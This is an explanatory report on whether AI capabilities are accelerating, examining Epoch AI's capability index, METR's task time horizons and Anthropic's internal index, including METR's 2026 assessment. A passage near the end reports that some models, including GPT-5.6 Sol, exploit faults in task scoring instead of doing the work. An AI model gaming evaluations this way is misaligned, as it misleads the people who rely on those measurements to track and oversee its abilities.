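Just before the break, the slope of *z* is *f*′(*y*(*T*)) · *b*₁. Just after it, the slope is *f*′(*y*(*T*)) · *b*₂. The factor *f*′(*y*(*T*)) is the same in both, because *y* has had no time to change, so it cancels:

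slope ratio of *z* = *b*₂/*b*₁ = slope ratio of *y*

Epoch AI's two lines meet at about 129.5 points on 8 April 2024. At that score, the stretched scale reduces both slopes by about a third, from 8.3 to 5.7 points a year and from 15.5 to 10.5, so the steeper line still rises 1.85 times as fast as the other.

Gradual curvature has no such protection. Differentiating again gives

d²*z*/d*t*² = *f*″(*y*) · (d*y*/d*t*)² + *f*′(*y*) · d²*y*/d*t*²

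If *y* is a straight line, the second term is zero, and *z* bends upward or downward according to the sign of *f*″. Conversely, any smoothly rising curve can be rescaled into a straight line. Even perfect data therefore could not establish gradual superexponential growth in "capability" until people agreed on a scale. A sharp break is much harder to straighten, because the rescaling would need a sudden change in slope at exactly the value of *y* where the break occurs.

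When a trend jumps as well as steepens, the ratio of its slopes depends on the scale. On the day the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stands at 137.3 and its line for other models at 132.6, so *f*′ differs between them and does not cancel. The ratio of their slopes is 2.2 on the published scale, 2.6 on the stretched scale and 1.8 on the compressed one. The jump appears on any increasing scale, though its size can change, because every such scale places 137.3 above 132.6.

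### Noisy data and long windows

The cancellation applies only at the break. Epoch AI's fitted slopes are closer to averages over long periods, 28 months before April 2024 and 19 months after. The record rose by about 50 points during that time, and the scale could stretch considerably over that range.

If capability rose steadily from 110 to 150 over four years, the score on the stretched scale would go from 120 to 130 in the first two years and from 130 to 150 in the next two. The score's average pace would double even though capability grew at a constant rate, and two lines fitted to these scores would have a slope ratio similar to Epoch AI's.

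An analyst could avoid this by measuring the slopes close to the break, but there is too little data. Only Claude 3 Opus set a record in the year before 8 April 2024, and fitting a slope takes at least two points. A longer window includes more models, but any stretching of the scale could then distort the ratio of the slopes.

However, to explain the whole ratio of 1.85, a smooth stretch of the scale would have to raise the measured slope by about 37% a year, because the midpoints of Epoch AI's two periods are about two years apart. If the stretch continued at that rate, the pace from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 should have been about 30% higher than the pace from o1-mini to GPT-5. The two paces were almost the same. Because individual models scatter, this is moderate evidence at best against the explanation. The evidence is weaker with Claude Fable 5.2 as the endpoint, where the expected increase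 is about 40% and the actual increase is about 25%.

### Newer tests reward reasoning more

A change of tests could alter the scale's slope at the level where the acceleration appears. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which are particularly good at such tasks, arrived the same year. If the index came to rely more on these kinds of tests, it would rise faster even if the models kept improving at the same pace.

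Suppose that models' knowledge improves by 5 points a year and their reasoning by 15, both at a constant rate. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 7 points a year. If the weights are then reversed, it rises by 13 points a year, 1.86 times as fast, only because the mix of tests has changed. These weights were chosen to match Epoch AI's ratio, and nobody knows the real ones. The invariance result does not apply here, because it assumes that *y* measures the same thing before and after the break.

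The ECI adds new benchmarks gradually and keeps old ones in the fit. But the best models have saturated the old ones, so newer benchmarks largely determine those models' positions on the index. The mix is still changing. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Epoch AI began tracking nine more benchmarks in June 2026, covering agentic work, cybersecurity, algorithm engineering, forecasting and research-level physics.

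Models with the same ECI can have very different strengths. In an early edition of the index, Epoch AI gave Claude Opus 4.1 without extended reasoning, o3-mini at medium effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same score of 138.6. On OTIS Mock AIME, the competition maths test, they scored 40%, 64% and 73%. Adding more tests like this one would tend to lift the two reasoning models above Opus.

Using the index's public code, Lewis also found that benchmarks from 2024 onward were about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and about twice as steep when the fit did not penalize large values. Because the index divides by steepness, a fit that underestimates a new benchmark's steepness by a fifth overstates the gains on that benchmark by a quarter. Epoch AI notes that steep benchmarks are likely to saturate quickly. They then need replacing sooner, and each replacement adds another join to the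 scale.

Lewis acknowledges that this evidence is far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, in which case the fit correctly accounts for the steepness and its capability estimates are accurate. Most results also come from recent models, with index scores near 150. Older, easier tests may look less steep because these models score near the ceiling on them, or because the data are too sparse to fit a good curve.

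### An artefact shared with time horizons

Lewis thinks the same kind of artefact could explain the 2024 acceleration in time horizons. METR's test suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and models' overall success rate on it starts rising faster at about 25%, roughly where the short tasks run out.

Longer tasks can separate models more sharply because they require many steps to go right. Suppose one model completes each step correctly 95% of the time and another 97%. On a single step, the better model has 1.7 times the odds of success. On a task with 50 independent steps, the success rates are 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8% and 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%, so the better model has 3.3 times the odds. Steady progress per step would then appear as faster progress once longer tasks dominate the measurement.

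The timing fits only part of this explanation. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend in time horizons to around February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. Reasoning tests that suit reasoning models cannot explain the gains by models on that trend that came before o1-preview. A shift to tests that separate all models more sharply still could, because its timing depends on when models reach those tests.

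### Checks on the benchmark mix

The most direct check is to recompute the index from a fixed set of benchmarks. Lewis did not do this, arguing that a smaller set would be so noisy that the acceleration would probably disappear even if it were real. In the exchange with Charlie, Lewis expected the acceleration to shrink only slightly if the index were limited to benchmarks older than the models they tested.

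Lewis suggested several other checks there:

- Choose benchmarks of equal steepness across the whole range, or only those that cover the levels just before and after the 2024 break.
- Rate each benchmark by how much multi-step reasoning it requires, then reweight the index to keep the average constant.
- Simulate models that improve steadily, and measure how far the benchmarks' curves must depart from a common S-shape to produce a break of the observed size.

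The simulation may be the most informative. If slight departures are enough to produce the break, then the break is little evidence about capability, but if it takes distortions much larger than those in real data, the objection is much weaker.

A single benchmark with fixed questions avoids the problem of a changing mix of benchmarks. WeirdML V2 is one such benchmark, and it shows no acceleration. On OTIS Mock AIME, however, the scores published by Epoch AI rose much faster after June 2024. GPT-4 scored 1% in March 2023, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7% in June 2024, o1-mini 47% in September 2024 and GPT-5 91% in August 2025.

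| Period | Odds multiplied by | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5 | 5.3 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini | 12 | 0.8 months |
| o1-mini to GPT-5 | 11 | 3.1 months |

The odds clearly jumped with the first reasoning model and seem to have grown faster afterwards. The faster growth is less certain because GPT-4's score of 1% is very close to zero. A true score of 0.5% would make the first doubling time 3.9 months, and 2% would make it 8 months. A changing mix of benchmarks cannot have caused either result, because this is a single test. But it covers only competition mathematics, which suits reasoning models especially well, so it cannot show that capability in general sped up.

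### Whether more weight on reasoning is a mistake

The acceleration might be real even if a reweighted index showed no break. Lewis conceded to Charlie that "true" or important capabilities may themselves depend more on reasoning at higher levels. If so, the benchmarks' growing emphasis on reasoning would reflect its growing importance.

A good engineering exam requires more reasoning than a good arithmetic test for young children, but few people would call it biased, because engineering work requires that reasoning too. If the hardest work in research and software also requires more reasoning, an index that kept its 2023 mix of benchmarks would miss much of the progress people care about.

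The disagreement is then partly about what the index is for. A heavier weight on reasoning is probably acceptable for estimating how soon AI systems could carry out research, but not for judging whether AI has improved faster across all kinds of work. Lewis notes that there is no standard answer to how much mathematics should count relative to verbal ability. Even for the first purpose, readers should hesitate to attribute the change in slope to the models, because it could still come from a faster shift in the tests.

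### Training for what the benchmarks measure

AI companies can also raise their scores by training for the tests. Sometimes benchmark questions leak into the training data, or a company trains its models on a test's format, and the score rises more than the underlying ability. When companies invest heavily in a skill such as programming, the models do get better at it, but the benchmarks may exaggerate how far that ability extends to other work.

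Neither effect necessarily creates an acceleration. If training for the tests added two points to every model's score, the slope would stay the same. To create an acceleration, such training would have to add more points each year or begin around 2024. A start around 2024 is plausible because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became more important at about that time.

Leaked questions should be detectable in the index's own data. For each benchmark, an analyst could fit the S-curve using only models released before the benchmark, then test whether later models score higher than the curve predicts for their ECI. Consistently higher scores would suggest that companies had trained for the test. An analyst could also compare scores on public and private tests, since a leak should raise the public scores more. Epoch AI's trend analyses include neither check.

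### More frequent releases

Companies now release leading models much more often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news article about the index, reports a median stay at the top of about seven weeks since February 2024. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

The effect on the trend depends on how the analyst treats the time between releases. Suppose capability inside the companies rises steadily by 10 points a year. With one release a year, the best public model is on average 5 points behind. With one release a month, it is 0.4 points behind. A chart of the best available score therefore gains an extra 4.6 points as releases go from yearly to monthly. If the analyst instead plots each model on its release day, all the points lie on the same line and the effect disappears.

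Drawing straight lines between successive records also removes the effect of frequent releases. Epoch AI still found the acceleration when it did this, so frequent releases are unlikely to explain the change in slope.

Having more competing models can also raise the record by chance. If ten equally good models compete for the top score instead of two, the highest of their noisy scores will be higher on average. With a typical error of 2 points per model, the difference is about 2 points. This would raise the record once, and would steepen the trend only while the number of competitors kept growing. The acceleration also appears in Epoch AI's fits to main numbered releases, which limit this effect.

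### Effort settings and spending on each answer

Epoch AI's early edition of the index scored effort settings separately, so it shows how much extra reasoning can add to a model's score. For some Claude models, the setting was a limit on the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model could use for reasoning.

| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 (no extended reasoning) | 142.5 (32,000 tokens) | +4.4 |
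| Claude Sonnet 4 | 136.3 (no extended reasoning) | 140.2 (32,000 tokens) | +3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 136.2 (no extended reasoning) | 139.2 (64,000 tokens) | +3.0 |
| Grok-3 mini | 137.5 (low) | 140.1 (high) | +2.6 |
| o3-mini | 138.6 (medium) | 140.5 (high) | +1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 (medium) | 149.6 (high) | −0.4 |

At 14 points a year, the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 equals almost four months of progress. But the gains shrink quickly as more tokens are used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.1 points from its first 16,000 tokens, 0.8 from the next 16,000 and only 0.1 from another 32,000.

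The choice of effort setting can also change the trend. From o1-mini to GPT-5, the index rose by 14.2 points a year with both models at high effort and by 16.2 with both at medium. The current practice of taking each model's best result gives a model tested at several settings more chances at a high score than an older model tested at only one. Refitting the trend with one setting per model would show how much this matters, but Epoch AI's trend analyses do not include one.

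Using more compute for reasoning can produce a trend break even if other improvements continue at the same pace. Before September 2024, leading models used little compute for reasoning. When companies increased it, scores jumped, and further increases then added to the yearly gain. This could explain both the jump and the steeper line in Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning and other models. The line would stay steeper only as long as compute for reasoning rose fast enough to offset diminishing returns.

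The right check is to hold spending constant, and the early edition allows a rough version of this for one product line. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the score without extended reasoning rose by 8.1 points, or 6.3 points a year. With extended reasoning for the newer model, it rose by 12.5 points, or 9.8 a year. Over a third of that 12.5-point gain came from the additional reasoning. The rate of 6.3 points a year is close to the 6 points a year that Epoch AI finds for non-reasoning models.

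This comparison probably overstates the role of spending. Anthropic trained the newer model to use extended reasoning, so switching it off also disables part of what the model learned. The early edition also had few benchmark results for each setting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores several points higher in later editions.

A similar check at the top of the index is to leave out OpenAI's Pro models and let the best remaining models set the records. This lowers the slope for reasoning models from 14.2 to 13.2 points a year, and the drop is a small part of the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning slopes. The check does not remove the effect of rising spending within the standard versions. That would require testing old and new models at the same cost per answer, whereas Epoch AI's fits use the best result regardless of cost.

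The better comparison depends on the question. A company paying for millions of answers needs to know what a model can do at a fixed price. A laboratory with one important research problem may be willing to pay a hundred times as much for a better answer, so the additional capability is real for that laboratory.

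## What task time horizons show

METR measures time horizons in hours of human work, a unit that benchmark indices lack. But this measure also has problems, and the worst affect the 2026 models, whose results could show whether the pace of growth is still increasing.

### From human times to a horizon

In January 2026, METR (2026) released the current version of its test suite, with 228 tasks. Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a result that a program can score. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to complete it as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

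An AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

The function σ is the S-curve from the ECI, and METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each AI model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon at any other success rate *p* is

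*h* · (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

which gives *h* · (1/4)^(1/*β*) at 80%.

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon was a little over one hour, which implies a *β* of roughly 0.6. With these values, the curve gives:

| Task length | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
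| Chance of success | 91% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

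METR's formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. Analysts therefore compare the ECI with the logarithm of the horizon, not with the horizon itself. METR bases difficulty on how long the tasks take humans, whereas Epoch AI estimates it from the AI models' scores. METR also fits a separate slope for each AI model, while the ECI has one for each benchmark.

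### Doubling times by starting date

METR calculated how quickly the horizon of the best models doubles, using three starting dates and two versions of its suite.

| Models released since | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
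| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Across the three windows, the doubling time is shorter the later the window starts, so horizons grew faster towards the end of the period than at the beginning. But both a one-time increase in the growth rate and a continuing acceleration would produce this pattern.

Two invented paths show how hard they are to tell apart. On the first, the horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months from then on. On the second, the number of doublings per year rises by 0.35 every year, with no break. Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each path, with data up to the end of 2025, gives:

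| Window | One break | Steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 6.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Since 2023 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Since 2024 | 4.0 months | 4.2 months |

By the end of 2028, the doubling time is still four months on the first path but has fallen to 2.8 months on the second. The figures METR published in January fit either kind of path. The estimate for the shortest window is based on the fewest models, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for it.

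The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its old suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the AI models were the same or nearly the same. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The change lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

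Epoch AI used horizons from the old suite to estimate a 40% speed-up in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. That speed-up is less than half the acceleration that Epoch AI found in the ECI with the same method. The new suite would probably show a larger speed-up, because it lowers the early horizons and raises the late ones. But agreement with the ECI would be weaker evidence if the shared artefact that Lewis suspects is real.

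Later data have not shortened the doubling time much. A chart by Poleg, using METR's results for models up to April 2026, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. If the trend were accelerating rapidly, the second figure should have fallen. But the chart adds only a few months of releases to a three-year series, and METR had meanwhile corrected an error that overstated recent horizons.

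### Errors that change the trend

METR made that correction on 3 March 2026. Its software had included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every fitted curve too shallow. The shallow curves tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth between them (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

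Cutting a time horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling. In the January figures, the horizon rises from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Cutting the last horizon by the full 20% lengthens the doubling time to 159 days. The same cut matters more over a shorter period: between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, it would lengthen the doubling time from 113 to 130 days.

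An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. If *h* becomes *kh*, its logarithm becomes ln *k* + ln *h*, which moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how far uncertainty about the human times affects the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

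Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If METR's stronger professionals tended to attempt the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short. The measured horizons of the best AI models would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship without that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, although the relationship is close to METR's assumption elsewhere. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier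 than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could make steady progress look like an acceleration around the time of the reported break. In Epoch AI's table of the old horizons, GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024, and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December. Most of that rise was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

But it doesn't explain the pace after that. The doubling times below use the old suite's figure for GPT-3 and the new suite's figures for the other models, as METR does for its long trend.

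| Period | Horizon | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, May 2020 to March 2023 | 9 seconds to 3.5 minutes | 225 days |
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2023 to February 2025 | 3.5 minutes to 1 hour | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, February to November 2025 | 1 hour to 5.3 hours | 113 days |

The fastest growth came in the last period, after the record horizon had passed 30 minutes. If progress was easiest in the middle period, the doubling times understate how fast progress in 2025 was by comparison. But the last row is very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which alone allows a doubling time from 76 to 182 days. A doubling time of 182 days would mean no acceleration since the middle period.

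### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

Some people expect superexponential growth in time horizons whatever the present data show. People can work on projects of almost any length because they notice and correct their mistakes. If an AI system could do the same, its success rate would not fall to 50% at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if such a system arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially before then.

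*AI 2027*, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, included a curve of this kind, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether real horizons will do so depends on how errors disappear. As a simple model, let an AI system make fatal mistakes at a constant rate of *λ* per hour of task length. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is e^(−*λt*), and its 50% horizon is

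*h* = ln 2 / *λ*

At a failure rate of 10% per hour, the 50% time horizon is about 7 hours. If the rate then falls by one percentage point a month, the horizon grows hyperbolically, reaching 14 hours after five months and 69 hours after nine, and becoming infinite after ten. If the rate instead halves every four months, the horizon doubles every four months, so it grows exponentially and never becomes infinite.

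The argument therefore assumes that the error rate reaches zero, but a system can be extremely useful without that. With one fatal mistake per 100,000 hours, the horizon would be about 69,000 hours, or some 35 years of full-time work. Steady exponential growth could reach that.

An infinite time horizon is easier to reach if the horizon is defined relative to human reliability. People also fail at long tasks, so a fixed success rate of 50% can be a higher standard than people meet. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead proposes defining the horizon as the task length up to which an AI model is at least as reliable as people.

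Under METR's formula, a human-relative horizon can grow faster than the ordinary 50% horizon. Suppose that people's success follows the curve with a 50% horizon of 20 hours and a slope of 0.5, and that an AI model's slope is 0.8. The model does better than people on tasks shorter than the point where the two curves cross, and worse on longer ones, so that point is its human-relative horizon. If the model's 50% horizon is 4 hours, the curves cross at 16 minutes. If it is 8 hours, they cross at 1.7 hours, and if it is 16 hours, they cross at 11 hours. Each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the human-relative one by more than six. If the model's slope also fell to 0.5 while its 50% horizon rose above 20 hours, the model would be more reliable than people at every task length, and its human-relative horizon would be infinite even though its 50% horizon was still finite.

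According to the post, superexponential growth fits this human-relative horizon better than it fits METR's, for which the evidence is still weak. METR's own comparison supports this assessment of its horizons, since an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one for models released from 2019 to March 2025. But those data end only a few months after the speed-up that Epoch AI dates to October 2024, so they provide little evidence about growth since then.

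Early measurements fell short of the *AI 2027* curve. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025), a reader noted that the curve gave an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was still at little more than one hour in February 2026, and even METR's most favourable alternative fits would only double that. This counts against a very steep curve, but a gentler one could start from the same horizons and still bend upward later. Even if horizons must eventually become infinite, that would not tell us when the bend begins.

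### The suite is too short for the best models

The time horizons of more recent models should be the best evidence on whether growth is still accelerating, but METR can no longer measure them well. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of those. When it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

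This is because the curve is shallow. With a *β* of 0.6, doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the success rate on a 12-hour task only from 50% to 60%. On 31 long tasks scored as pass or fail, chance alone typically moves a model's success rate by about 9 percentage points, so the 10-point gain from a full doubling is barely larger than the noise.

The fitted curve also depends on tasks far from the horizon. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this is strictly better performance. Removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

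Other reasonable choices have effects of similar size:

- Alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public, about 15% of the suite, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and nearly all the difference comes from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks at which the model is unusually good.
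- Correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best horizons by about 30%, though METR cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates.

METR still regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of the choices in the analysis.

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That range is 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at the pace since 2023. A single measurement this imprecise cannot distinguish the steady and doubling paths in the earlier ECI example, which differ by only about 0.3 doublings after six months.

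Cheating causes an even larger range for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models exploit faults in a task's scoring instead of doing the work, so METR searches the attempts for such cases and has people review them. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. The upper figure is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite, so it is extrapolated from the fitted curve rather than observed. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, enough to make growth appear either stalled or dramatically accelerating, depending on which is plotted.

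### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

METR has started to replace the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest results. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. That is no sign of a slowdown, but it does not test whether growth is exponential or faster.

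The same results show a weakness in AI models' judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Such tasks are hard to score without an automatic check and hard to measure in human time, because spending twice as long on a bad research idea does not make it a good one.

METR had started using such tasks before the update. To assess how Claude Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, METR (2026) gave it five difficult tasks in September. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a set of rated conceptual arguments. A few hard tasks can show what a new model can do, but estimating a growth curve requires comparable results from many models over several years.

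Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer visually. If horizons double every 131 days, these tasks lag by about two years. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, so a short horizon does not by itself mean slow growth.

Even within software and research, benchmark tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the published trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their staff use AI. It finds that AI completes much shorter tasks at these companies than METR's chart or the ECI suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend predicts.

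Horizons could be many times shorter and still double just as fast, so the lower level alone would not contradict an acceleration. The slower growth challenges it more directly, but four months at one company is a short record, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate. Fixed tasks avoid that problem, but METR needs many more long ones, with measured human completion times, to show whether horizons are still doubling faster each year.

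## Anthropic's internal index and METR's assessment of it

Public benchmark indices mostly cover released models. Anthropic also scores its unreleased models, and in 2026 it let METR examine the results. METR concluded that the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, a much larger change than the public ECI shows.

### An index built mostly on private tests

Anthropic's version of the ECI, the AECI, first appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's abilities and safety tests. A day after publishing the card, Anthropic (2026) changed the index's name so that readers would not confuse it with Epoch AI's public index.

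The AECI applies the ECI's statistical method to a larger set of tests. According to a reference page titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, which Anthropic combines with Epoch AI's public data. The extra tests should make a new model's position more precise. However, the internal and public results overlap very little, so an AECI of 160 is not equivalent to an ECI of 160. Slope ratios are easier to compare because each one uses scores from a single index.

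Outsiders cannot check the AECI as they can the ECI. Lewis used Epoch AI's public code to examine how steep the newer benchmarks are, but outsiders cannot do the same for benchmarks whose results are private. Anthropic published the AECI scores only as a chart, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off it for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

### How a jump affects the slope ratio

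To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined lines to the scores of its own leading models and calculates the ratio of the lines' slopes. Epoch AI used the same ratio for the 2024 trend break.

The line Anthropic fitted to its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored 1.0 point above the line, which Anthropic considered within the normal scatter. Because Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not directly affect the slope ratio.

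One unusually high score can produce very different slope ratios. Suppose the old line holds until the break, and a steeper line then runs from the break to Mythos Preview. If the break comes Δ years before Mythos Preview, the slope ratio is

1 + 5.8/(13.6 · Δ)

| Break before Mythos Preview | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 points a year | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 25 points a year | 1.9 |
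| 12 months | 19 points a year | 1.4 |

The score is the same in every row and Mythos Preview is the only model above the old line, so the ratio depends more on the chosen break date than on the pace of research. Later models make the estimate more reliable. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and growth then returned to the old rate, the ratio should fall as more results come in.

A one-off jump was a reasonable explanation in April, because Mythos Preview belongs to a larger class of models than the Opus series, and a larger model can score higher without any change in the speed of research. Opus 4.7's score supported this explanation, since faster research should eventually have improved the Opus models too, although Opus 4.7 may have come too early to show it.

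### Anthropic's threshold of a doubling

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety commitments to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI. A slope ratio of 2 alone does not meet it, because the pace can also rise for other reasons.

Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI had sped up its research stayed below a factor of two in 2026. In its public risk report in August, the company stated that the speedup was considerable but less than twofold. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7.

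The August statement obscured some of Anthropic's doubt. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public risk report with the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

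METR had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

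### What METR could examine

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They had access to:

- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks
- measures of training compute and of how efficiently Anthropic used it
- records of algorithmic progress in both the initial training and the later reinforcement learning
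- staff surveys, headcounts and figures on the amount of code written
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic also withheld some information that it considered too sensitive, though METR says this happened in only a small number of cases.

The data included several models the public had not seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones by the codenames METR received. Training ended in July for Model 2, between August and September for Model 3, and between September and October for Model 4.

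METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newer trend is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one was about 15. By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as in the previous two, from October 2023 to October 2025.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the statistical estimate. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and their estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR reports that the team still disagreed after seeing the evidence.

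The conclusion contradicted earlier expectations. METR reasoned that research tends to have diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so a clear acceleration would require some other input to grow very fast. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

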